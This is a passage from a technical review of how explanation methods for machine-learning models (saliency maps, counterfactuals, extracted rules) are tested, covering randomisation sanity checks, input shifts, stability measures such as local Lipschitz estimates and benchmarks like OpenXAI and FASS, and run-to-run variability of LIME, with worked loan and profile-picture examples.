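| 5 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

After five layers, the map is the same for both classes to two decimal places. The last layer decides which class the network predicts, but it can change only the overall scale of the map, and normalising the map for display removes that difference. For a picture of a cat and a dog, Sixt and colleagues got practically the same LRP map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Other researchers had used this form of LRP to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

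DeepLIFT was the only method of this type to pass, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it works backward through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's maps also became nearly independent of the later layers. The ordinary gradient doesn't have this problem, and neither does the simplest version of LRP, which equals gradient × input in many common networks.

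*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably, as showing the information in the input that the network uses for its decision rather than scoring the pixels. That may make them useful for some purposes, but their values will still mislead a reader who takes them as importance scores.

### Criticisms of the test

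Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. A picture from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so a map of a random network might highlight the digit, just as a good map of a trained network should. The two maps may then look alike even if the method depends on the model.

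To avoid this problem, they designed tasks in which they knew which part of the picture the network had to use. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network was trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another task, each picture showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

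This result doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with networks in which every layer was random or trained on a different task. Even a map that depends only on the early layers would change in that comparison, so the result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it depends on the last layers.

Binder and colleagues criticise how the test measures similarity. SSIM multiplies two factors, one of which is

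(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average and the score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that returned random numbers would therefore pass easily. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so part of their good score may come from the noise.

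A second criticism is that randomising the last layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the grass matter, so a faithful map should ignore it both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay strong. If the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula gives only about a 3 per cent chance that random weights will make the weaker group's total contribution larger. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

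Binder and colleagues also found that the randomisation test can reverse the ranking from a removal test. On 1,000 photographs, they blurred the regions ranked highest in each map. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, but worse than them when the weights were randomised. Removal tests are too unreliable to settle which ranking is right. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, and advise against ranking methods by how much their maps change.

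### Repairs, and where the verdicts stand

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The first averages the maps of about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that noise counts for less. The second avoids comparing maps directly. It randomises the whole network and measures

(complexity of the new map − complexity of the original) / complexity of the original.

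Complexity here means the entropy of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many levels. A faithful map should become more disordered when the network does, so a positive result is good.

The second repair ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the original finding. No method was consistently best, and some scored below a map of random numbers in certain settings. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test's scores stayed the same after trivial disturbances and changed after serious ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the second repair between 0.55 and 0.74. One of the repairs scored higher than the original in each of the 16 settings, often by a small margin.

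All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues examined changed at least somewhat, so all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test. The claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model at all is therefore too strong, but the evidence that it and similar methods depend little on the last layers still stands. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every image method that doesn't modify the gradients responds to the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a review from July 2026, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the test.

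Researchers also still use the original test to support new methods, and sometimes overinterpret the results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and random noise would also produce low similarity.

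### A routing network

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) combined the test with removal, using neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers by choosing one stop at a time. For each choice, a gradient map identified the most important stop. Afifi altered that stop's data and recorded how often the network chose differently, then repeated this on a copy of the network with random weights.

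| Part that reads the map of customers | Choices changed, trained | Choices changed, random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 47% | 27% | about 1.7 |
| Graph network | 49% | 12% | about 4.2 |
| Graph network with specialised sub-networks | 47% | 14% | about 3.5 |

Afifi treats a ratio near 1 as a sign that the explanation persists after the weights are destroyed, and concludes that part of the attention network's saliency comes from its design rather than its training.

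The ratio is hard to interpret, though, because it doesn't compare the maps. The three trained networks have almost the same results, so nearly all of the difference comes from the random copies. A map that correctly identified the most influential stop in a random network would change many of that network's choices, which would lower the ratio and make a faithful method look bad. The random attention network may also have given the stops nearly equal probabilities. Its choices changed 27 per cent of the time, but the log-probability of the original choice fell by only 0.01 on average, compared with 6.18 for the trained network.

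### Shifting the inputs

An explanation can also change when the model's behaviour hasn't. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) test for this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They take a network whose first layer computes w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They add the same shift m to every input and replace b with b − w · m. The first layer of the new network then computes

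w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b,

exactly as before, and the later layers are identical. If f₁ is the old network and f₂ the new one, f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every input. The only difference is how the data are written down, so Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanation should stay the same.

Suppose the lender using the loan model starts recording debt as the difference from the average debt of 1. The applicant's recorded debt changes from 1.5 to 0.5, and the formula becomes income − (debt + 1)², so every applicant still gets the same score.

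| Explanation | Original records | Shifted records |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −3) | (1, −3) |
| Gradient × input | (2, −4.5) | (2, −1.5) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (2, −2.25) | (2, −1.25) |
| Change in debt that gets the loan | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Rule for the refusal | debt at least 1.42, income at most 2 | debt at least 0.42, income at most 2 |

The gradient is unchanged because both networks have the same slope at matching inputs. Gradient × input changes because the input has changed. In integrated gradients, the zero baseline used to represent a person with no debt and now represents a person with average debt. In general, a zero baseline for the new network corresponds to a baseline of −m for the old one.

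The distance term in Wachter and colleagues' formula depends only on the difference between the original input and the counterfactual. If u is the best counterfactual for x in the old network, u + m is therefore the best one for x + m in the new network, and the applicant has to make the same change. A rule's thresholds also move by m, so the rule covers the same people with the same precision, provided that the candidate conditions move with the data. If Anchors kept its old bins after the shift, it could return a different rule.

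Kindermans and colleagues tested only saliency methods, using a digit classifier and a second version that took pixel values from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both, but gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, because the shift changed the value of black too. That baseline also failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number. The researchers also chose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. SmoothGrad passed when the method it averaged passed, and failed when that method failed.

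Each integrated gradients map is correct for its own baseline. The mistake is using zero as the baseline without asking what it represents, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also attributes sensitivity to the baseline to an unstated choice. Counterfactuals and rules avoid the problem because they don't need a baseline. Guided backpropagation also passes this test, so passing is little evidence that a method takes the last layers into account.

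### Counterfactuals and rules from a random network

Counterfactuals and extracted rules should pass the randomisation test almost automatically, because they come from the model's outputs. If random weights change those outputs, the explanations will normally change too.

Few researchers have tested whether counterfactual explanations change when the model's weights are randomised. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) derives its saliency map from a small change to the image that alters the predicted class, so the map is close to a counterfactual. As the researchers randomised more of the network, the highlighted areas spread from the main object to other objects and textured regions, and eventually almost disappeared. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) randomised only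 the last layer and measured the rank correlation between the old and new explanations. It was 0.30 for both the gradient and integrated gradients, 0.11 for SHAP, and 0.26 for a method labelled CFX, which appears to be a counterfactual method. On this evidence, counterfactuals respond to the weights about as much as gradients do.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) used an image generator to produce realistic counterfactuals for several classifiers, including an untrained one. None of the counterfactuals for the untrained network were valid. The changes to the images were small and the results looked realistic, but almost 20 per cent of the images switched class according to a separate measure of what they showed. The untrained network had learned nothing about the classes, so these switches presumably came from the generator. A convincing counterfactual image can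 therefore reflect the generator more than the model it is supposed to explain, although checking validity would expose the problem in this case.

None of these studies tested extracted rules, and no well-known study seems to have done so. Passing the test would be little evidence that the rules were right. For example, the surrogate "refuse anyone with a second card, approve the rest" closely matched a lender who looked only at debt. If random weights reversed the lender's formula, so that it approved people with high debts, the surrogate would become "approve anyone with a second card, refuse the rest". The explanation would pass the test because it had completely reversed, even though neither lender looked at the card.

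## Whether similar inputs get similar explanations

An explanation should change when someone scrambles the model's weights, but it is less obvious how much it should change when only the input changes slightly. Two loan applicants with nearly identical finances, both refused, would probably expect similar reasons. An explanation method is stable if a slight change to the input that doesn't change the prediction also leaves the explanation much the same.

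*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) describes a website whose software rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. Let x be the person's average brightness minus the background's, scaled so that the software accepts a picture when x² is at least 1. The score is then x² − 1.

The software refuses two almost uniformly grey pictures, one with x = 0.01 and one with x = −0.01. The gradient, 2x, is 0.02 for the first and −0.02 for the second. The nearest accepted picture is at x = 1 for the first and x = −1 for the second, so one user hears that the person should be lighter and the other that the person should be darker. The rule "x between −1 and 1, so refused" is exactly right for both pictures.

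### Measuring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the most widely used measure, the local Lipschitz estimate. If e(x) is the explanation for input x, written as a list of numbers, the estimate is

L(x) = max over u within ε of x, of ‖e(x) − e(u)‖ / ‖x − u‖,

where ‖ ‖ is straight-line length. It is the largest ratio, anywhere near x, between the change in the explanation and the change in the input, so a high value means low stability. A computer has to search for the worst neighbour u. If the features are categories, which can't change by tiny amounts, the search covers only real records within ε of x.

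For the two grey pictures, the ratios are very different:

| Explanation | x = 0.01 | x = −0.01 | Change in explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Change needed to reach the nearest accepted picture | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.98 | 99 |
| Rule | between −1 and 1 | between −1 and 1 | none | 0 |

The counterfactual looks even worse for closer pictures. At x = 0.001 and −0.001 its ratio is 999, while the gradient's is still 2.

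These ratios don't show that the gradient is about fifty times as stable as the counterfactual, because a gradient is measured in units of the score, and those units are arbitrary. If the software multiplied every score by 50, it would accept and refuse the same pictures, but the gradient's ratio would be 100. The ratio would also be 100 if the score were |x| − 1, which gives the same decisions but has a slope that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The counterfactual and the rule depend only on the decisions, so their ratios wouldn't change in either case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of the estimate is ideal in itself and use it only to compare methods, but even a comparison needs explanations in comparable units.

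Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for feature scores, use relative changes instead. Their relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max over u, of (‖e(x) − e(u)‖ / ‖e(x)‖) / (‖x − u‖ / ‖x‖),

where u has to be a neighbour of x with the same predicted class. Two variants divide by the relative change in the model's output probabilities or in its internal activations. Despite the word "stability", low values are good.

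For the grey pictures, the gradient and the counterfactual both score 1 because each explanation reverses completely, as does the input. Using relative changes therefore solves the problem of units, but the scores depend on where zero is. If the software added 10 to every recorded value of x, both scores would rise from 1 to about 1,000. Kindermans and colleagues criticised some saliency methods for being sensitive to this sort of shift, and the measure used here is sensitive to it too.

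Rules have no obvious distance between them. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, compare only which features the rules mention. If F and G are the two sets of features, their Jaccard overlap is

J = |F ∩ G| / |F ∪ G|,

which is 1 if the rules use the same features and 0 if they share none. Ramon and colleagues applied it to rules from resampled training data, but it works just as well for the rules that two similar inputs receive.

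They call this syntactic stability. Semantic stability is whether two explanations lead to the same predictions. An explanation can have one without the other. In the earlier example of the lender who looks only at debt, the rules "debt above 1, so refused" and "has a second card, so refused" have an overlap of 0, although they agree on 98 per cent of applicants.

The opposite can happen in the loan model, where the score is income − debt². Suppose two refused applicants both have an income of 0.9, and their debts are 1.41 and 1.43. The rule "debt at least 1.42 and income at most 2, so refused" covers only the applicant with the larger debt. A method could give the other applicant the rule "debt at least 1 and income below 1, so refused", which also has no exceptions. The Jaccard overlap between the features in the two rules is 1 because both rules use debt and income. But only 37 per cent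 of the applicants covered by at least one of the rules are covered by both.

To compute a Lipschitz estimate for these rules, a tester would have to encode them as numbers. The ratio is 0 if every feature that a rule mentions is encoded as 1, but 54 if the rules are encoded by their thresholds, (1.42, 2) and (1, 1).

### Fragile saliency maps

Much of the concern about stability began with an attack on saliency maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to an image that would alter its map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They found such changes for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) therefore lists the robustness of saliency maps as a myth.

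An ordinary adversarial attack pushes an image across the boundary between two predictions. An attack on the explanation can instead move the image along the boundary, leaving the prediction unchanged. For 1,000 small photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the prediction fastest and the direction that changes the saliency map fastest. They found that these directions can be at right angles, so a network can be robust against one attack and vulnerable to the other.

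Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, explain the effect by curvature. All the inputs with a given score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface keeps the score constant, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. A step of 0.1 along a circular contour turns the gradient by about 6 degrees if the circle's radius is 1, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

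The contours of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and at a kink the gradient jumps. Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the kinks by replacing ReLU with the function

softplus(t) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βt)),

which is rounder the smaller β is. They prove an upper limit on how much the gradient can change between two inputs with the same score, and this limit is proportional to β. A smoother function also changes the network's outputs a little, so the steadier map describes a slightly different model.

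Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested a wider range of methods. On tabular data, they explained random forests, which have no useful gradients, so they could test only LIME and SHAP. On 100 images of handwritten digits, they also tested gradient-based methods. Small changes to the input affected the explanations from every method, but LIME's most of all, because LIME scores whole patches of an image and a small change can alter many pixels of the explanation at once. In a larger photograph of a bull mastiff, the predicted probability moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, while the gradient map changed drastically.

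They concluded that methods such as LIME and SHAP, which query the model on altered inputs, tend to be less stable than gradient-based methods. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, the search for the worst neighbour tried only 40 neighbours per input instead of 200. This favoured them, since a shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum. However, the scores of different methods are in different units, so the exact ratios between them mean little.

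### SmoothGrad and a continuous LIME

In theory, LIME need not be less stable than a gradient method. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a simplified version for continuous features. It draws random inputs from a Gaussian distribution around x and fits a linear function to the model's outputs, with equal weight for every input. SmoothGrad draws inputs in the same way but averages the model's gradients. With unlimited samples, both methods give feature i the value

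cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²,

where a is the random input, aᵢ its value for feature i, and σ the standard deviation of the noise.

The two explanations are identical, so a limit on the instability of one applies to the other. The neighbourhoods of two close inputs overlap almost entirely, so averages over them can't differ by much. According to the paper, the Lipschitz ratio is never more than G/(2σ), where G is the greatest length of the model's gradient, so more noise (a larger σ) makes the explanation steadier.

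The effect can be large, as the score |x| − 1 shows. Between x = 0.01 and x = −0.01, the plain gradient has a ratio of 100. With σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad returns about 0.04 and −0.04, so its ratio is only 4. This still exceeds the paper's limit, which is 2.5 here, so the published constant is too small. A limit of G/σ, which is 5 here, is safe, and the paper's main conclusion still holds.

The theorem doesn't cover the usual version of LIME, which sorts continuous features into bins. The theorem also assumes unlimited samples. For a given accuracy, the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number the simplified LIME needs grows faster than linearly with the number of features. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the theory requires, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than LIME.

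Even a small sampling error can make a stability score far too high. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad's slope for the loan applicant's debt is typically off by about 0.06. If a tester compares her with someone whose debt differs by 0.001 and draws new noise for each, the sampling errors alone produce a ratio of around 80, when the correct ratio is 2.

This is probably why SmoothGrad did so badly in the OpenXAI benchmark. The table gives results for logistic regression on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records. The values are logarithms, and lower is better.

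| Method | Relative to the change in input | Relative to the change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.78 | −1.20 |
| Gradient | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Gradient × input | 0.47 | 3.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 8.87 | 10.71 |
| LIME | 9.59 | 11.34 |
| SHAP | 10.01 | 13.88 |
| Random numbers | 12.84 | 14.78 |

A method with a proof of stability was at least 7,000 times less stable than the plain gradient, and its stability was much closer to that of random numbers. The model can't be the cause, because logistic regression applies the same weights to every applicant. The results also support Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's findings, this time with a measure that doesn't depend on the units of the scores.

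### Comparing only inputs with the same prediction

If a small change to the input alters the prediction, the explanation should change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), a benchmark by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), therefore discards every pair of images for which the network's top prediction differs. OpenXAI's formula already contains this condition, although the FASS paper says that earlier benchmarks, including OpenXAI, ignore it. FASS adds a wider set of changes, such as rotating an image by 15 degrees, making it brighter or compressing it heavily.

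The tests covered four saliency methods and four networks on about 70,000 images. The overall score averages three measures of similarity between the two maps: SSIM, the patch-by-patch index used in randomisation tests; rank correlation; and the Jaccard overlap between their 100 highest values. The table gives the results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with higher scores being better.

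| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, rescaled | Overlap of top 100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

GradientSHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients. The four methods ranked in the same order on two other image collections, and the choice of method affected the results more than the choice of network.

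FASS rescales rank correlations from the usual range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, which makes them look stronger than they are, since two unrelated maps get 0.5. On the usual scale, the correlation is 0.93 for Grad-CAM but only 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.16 for LIME.

FASS also takes points from correct maps when an image is rotated or shifted sideways. If someone rotates a picture of a dog, a good map should rotate with it, but FASS compares the two maps pixel by pixel without turning one back. Grad-CAM loses fewer points because its maps are coarse, and a blurred patch still overlaps its original position after a small rotation, so its lead may partly reflect low resolution.

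The published figures for how many pairs passed the filter also contradict each other. Averaged over all networks and collections, the reported pass rate is 0.1 per cent for sideways shifts, with a maximum of 0.6 per cent, and about 1 per cent for extra brightness or compression. Yet the reported average on ImageNet over all five kinds of change is 63 per cent, which is impossible if three of the five are near zero. The filter is a good idea, but it is unclear how many images some of the scores come from.

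Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out that a stable map may still be wrong. A program that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score for stability.

### Rules under the same test

The rule for the grey pictures doesn't change, but that is because someone who knew the model wrote it. A program has to search for a rule and may find a different one for a slightly different input.

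*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) directly tested whether similar records get similar rules. The researchers took 100 records from each of three data sets, made 50 copies of each with too little noise to change the predictions, and counted the different rules for each record and its copies. Anchors gave an average of 10, 7 and 14 different rules on the three data sets. The paper's own method, which looks for short rules that nearly guarantee the prediction, gave between 1.1 and 1.5.

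On COMPAS, the criminal-justice data set, Anchors gave an average of 7 different rules even when all the copies of the input were identical, because its search relies on random samples. Noise in the input was therefore not the main cause of the inconsistency. The comparison comes from the developers of the rival method, but that method gave nearly the same rule every time, which shows that rule-based explanations are not inherently inconsistent.

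Bodria and colleagues ran the same stability test on feature scores and rules. They trained logistic regression and two boosted-tree models, XGBoost and CatBoost, on each of two datasets, Adult (census records) and German Credit. Each cell of the table gives fidelity (higher is better), then instability, based on the local Lipschitz estimate (lower is better).

| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | LORE |
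|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.979 / 24.4 | 0.613 / 1.5 | 0.989 / 22.4 | 0.984 / 21.8 |
| Adult, XGBoost | 0.977 / 10.2 | 0.877 / 2.2 | 0.978 / 26.5 | 0.982 / 30.0 |
| Adult, CatBoost | 0.960 / 0.35 | 0.777 / 0.03 | 0.988 / 6.5 | 0.989 / 27.8 |
| German, logistic regression | 0.984 / 18.9 | 0.910 / 19.0 | 0.730 / 101 | 0.983 / 622 |
| German, XGBoost | 0.999 / 26.1 | 0.821 / 38.4 | 0.802 / 121 | 0.982 / 726 |
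| German, CatBoost | 0.979 / 2.5 | 0.670 / 15.9 | 0.620 / 124 | 0.981 / 757 |

LORE's fidelity is at least 0.98 in every row, but on German Credit with XGBoost its instability is 726, compared with 26 for LIME. A rule can match the model very well around one applicant and still be quite different from the rule for a similar applicant. On Adult, SHAP is by far the most stable method but has the lowest fidelity.

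Rule-based explanations aren't always less stable. On Adult with logistic regression, LORE's instability is 21.8, slightly lower than LIME's 24.4. This difference could easily be chance, because each figure is an average over only 30 records and LORE's individual results here have a standard deviation of 11.8. The gaps on German Credit are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

The fidelity figures come from only 50 records. Bodria and colleagues write that fidelity is above 90 per cent for all the methods, but 8 of their 24 values are lower, and the lowest is 0.613. SHAP doesn't fit a surrogate, so they trained a classifier on the sum of its values to get a fidelity score for it. They also seem to have let Anchors return rules with a precision as low as 0.40 instead of the usual minimum of 0.95, which may be why its fidelity fell to 0.62 in one case.

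The most serious difficulty is that Bodria and colleagues don't explain how they turned rules into the numbers a Lipschitz estimate needs. They acknowledge that the methods return different types of explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about Anchors, whose rules contain no numerical score for each feature. If the encoding used thresholds, a feature with a wide range, such as loan size in German Credit, could dominate the result. If it used a 1 for each feature in the rule and a 0 for every other feature, swapping one feature for another would change the explanation by about 1.4, which gives a ratio of about 141 for two applicants 0.01 apart. LIME's coefficients usually change by small fractions, so its ratio would normally be lower even if its explanations were no more consistent to a reader.

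The number 726 therefore doesn't mean that LORE is 28 times less stable than LIME in any sense that matters to an applicant. Comparing LORE with Anchors, the other rule method, is safer if both used the same encoding. On German Credit, LORE was about six times less stable than Anchors for all three models. LORE's instability ranged only from 622 to 757 across the models, while LIME's varied tenfold, which suggests that much of LORE's instability comes from the data or from the method itself. LORE creates new artificial neighbours for every input, and *Epistemic Uncertainty in Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that the size, shape and sampling of a neighbourhood can change the resulting rule, even for the same input.

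In the table, both rule methods have far higher instability on German Credit than both kinds of feature score, which is evidence against rules being generally more reliable. The table leaves out gradient maps and counterfactuals, so we can't use it to compare all three kinds of explanation.

### Why one piece of advice has to jump

Counterfactuals have a stability problem that better software cannot remove. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some models, an explanation consisting of a single direction cannot both change smoothly with the input and always give useful advice.

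Here, an explanation provides recourse if a user can get the desired decision by moving in the direction it gives, without going further than some limit δ. If several directions work, the explanation may give any of them, and if none works, it may give anything. "Smooth" here means continuous, so the explanation must not jump when the input changes by a tiny amount.

The profile pictures show how the proof works. Suppose users can change x by at most 1.5.

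1. A refused picture with x below −0.5 can reach −1 but not 1. The user has to lower x, so the explanation must be negative.
2. A refused picture with x above 0.5 can reach 1 but not −1, so the explanation must be positive.
3. A picture between −0.5 and 0.5 can reach both. The explanation may be positive or negative, but it can't be zero, because zero gives the user no direction.
4. A continuous explanation can't go from negative to positive without being zero somewhere in between. But everywhere in between, zero is forbidden.

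The conflict depends on the limit on how far users can change x. If they could change it by only 0.5, pictures near zero could not be accepted, so the explanation could pass through zero there without misleading anyone. If they could change it by 2, "raise x" would be good advice for every refused picture. The conflict arises when some refused pictures can be accepted only by raising x, others only by lowering it, and those in between by either. The general theorem is that for any limit, and for many definitions of a successful change, some continuous model has this problem. For inputs with many features, the proof places a similar example along a straight line.

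Each method's explanations either change smoothly with the input or always give a direction that works, but not both. SmoothGrad returns 2x, which changes smoothly but gives no direction at x = 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero return x², which is also smooth. Read as a direction, though, this positive value means raising x, which is bad advice for a picture at x = −0.9. The nearest counterfactual always works, so it has to change abruptly at some input.

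Integrated gradients is meant to divide up a score, and the theorem is no objection to a saliency map used only for that. But Xuan and colleagues found in their interviews that people don't always separate this use from reading the map as advice about which direction to move in.

Even a single jump can affect a range of inputs. In the picture example, the only jump is at x = 0, but every picture within 0.01 of that point has a neighbour no more than 0.02 away that gets the opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues expect such jumps in most models of any complexity, including neural networks and decision trees.

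For some models, the nearest counterfactual never jumps. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for straight-line distance when the desired region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The loan model meets this condition because everyone on the line between two approved applicants is also approved. The change that a refused applicant needs never shifts by more than her own position does, so its Lipschitz ratio is at most 1. The gradient's ratio reaches 2 when her debt changes, so the counterfactual is more stable here.

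Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning all the useful directions instead of one. For the grey picture at 0.01, the options would be to raise x by 0.99 or lower it by 1.01. For the picture at −0.01, they would be to raise x by 1.01 or lower it by 0.99. The ratio for each option is 1, compared with 99 for the single nearest counterfactual. DiCE already returns several counterfactuals, but its search isn't guaranteed to find the same options for both pictures. If only one direction is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would give up smoothness rather than recourse, which seems right for someone who needs a picture accepted.

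The theorem doesn't apply to rules, because a rule doesn't guarantee recourse. The rule for the pictures happens to show both ways to change the decision, but most rules don't. If someone with a debt of 1.5 and an income of 1.9 lowers her debt to 1.41, she no longer satisfies the rule "debt at least 1.42 and income at most 2", but the lender still refuses her.

### Whether the explanation should change with the model

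If the model treats two similar inputs differently, a faithful explanation has to show it, but all these measures count a change in the explanation as a fault. The two grey pictures get different advice because the shortest way to be accepted is different for each. Ghorbani and colleagues defend saliency maps in a similar way, attributing the fragility they found to the network rather than to the methods that explain it.

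Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that whether similar inputs get similar explanations depends partly on the model. They define the astuteness of an explanation method as the probability that two random inputs within a distance r of each other get explanations that differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. If the model's output never changes by more than L per unit of distance, exact SHAP values never change by more than 2√d × L per unit of distance, where d is the number of features. They prove similar limits for other methods that remove features, and find in experiments that smoother models get more consistent explanations.

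With 20 features, the limit still lets SHAP values change about nine times as fast as the output, so a steady model doesn't guarantee a steady explanation. A steady output guarantees even less for gradients. For example, the score |x| − 1 never changes by more than 1 per unit of x, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. SHAP values are calculated from differences between outputs, so a smooth output helps keep them steady, while a steady gradient also requires a smooth slope. In theory, SHAP should therefore often be steadier than gradients, and its poor result in OpenXAI probably comes from estimating the values with too few samples.

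Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise that happened to matter for a single image. But someone who wants to learn about the subject itself, such as which symptoms indicate a disease, needs the features that the model uses consistently. They argue that an explanation for this second purpose may have to be even more stable than the model.

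With a simple model, it is easier to tell whether differences between explanations come from the model or the explanation method. If a lender approves anyone whose income is at least as large as their debt, the gradient of income − debt is (1, −1) for everyone, so a saliency method that gives neighbours different slopes is wrong. Rules are harder to judge because the boundary of this model is a slanted line, while a rule with one threshold per feature describes a box. No single box fits along the whole line, so applicants at different points on it need different rules, even though the lender applies one formula to all of them. This may account for some of LORE's instability with logistic regression. For a model made of decision trees, one rule can be right for a large group of neighbours. The gradient is also stable for such a model, but only because it is zero almost everywhere.

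It may be fairer to test all three kinds of explanation by whether the explanation for one input is still true of its neighbour. *The Shape of Explanations* (2023) calls rules resistant to perturbation in roughly this sense, because a rule applies to a whole region around the input. The rule for the grey picture at 0.01 is also true of the one at −0.01. The counterfactual also passes, despite its ratio of 99, because the software accepts a picture with x = 1 whichever picture the user started from, although x = 1 is no longer the nearest option. The gradient fails, despite its ratio of 2, because a small increase in x raises the score at 0.01 but lowers it at −0.01.

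Several of the 10 or 14 rules that Anchors found for noisy copies of one record may also have been true of the original record. Even so, an applicant who compared her rule with her neighbour's might wrongly conclude that the lender had judged them by different standards.

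## Whether explanations survive a second run or a retrained model

Methods that sample at random, such as Anchors, can explain the same prediction differently each time they run. Retraining the model can also change an explanation or make it false. Knab and colleagues list both among LIME's stability problems and point out that a reader who sees an explanation change can't tell what caused it. Drawing more samples can make a random method give the same explanation each time, but it can't show how a retrained model will behave.

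### Running the same method twice

The plain gradient, gradient × input, Grad-CAM, and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline are deterministic, so the same network and input always give the same map. SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP normally draw random samples, as do Anchors and LORE. Among counterfactual methods, looking up the nearest training example with the wanted prediction gives the same answer every time, but Wachter's search starts from several random points, and many newer methods draw random candidates.

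Fixing the random seed makes a random method repeatable, but this only hides the problem, because the program then returns the same arbitrary choice every time.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary. They ran LIME with ten different seeds on each of 100 photographs and compared the 20 highest-scoring patches from every pair of runs. At LIME's default width, the average Jaccard overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs typically shared only 11 or 12 of their 20 patches.

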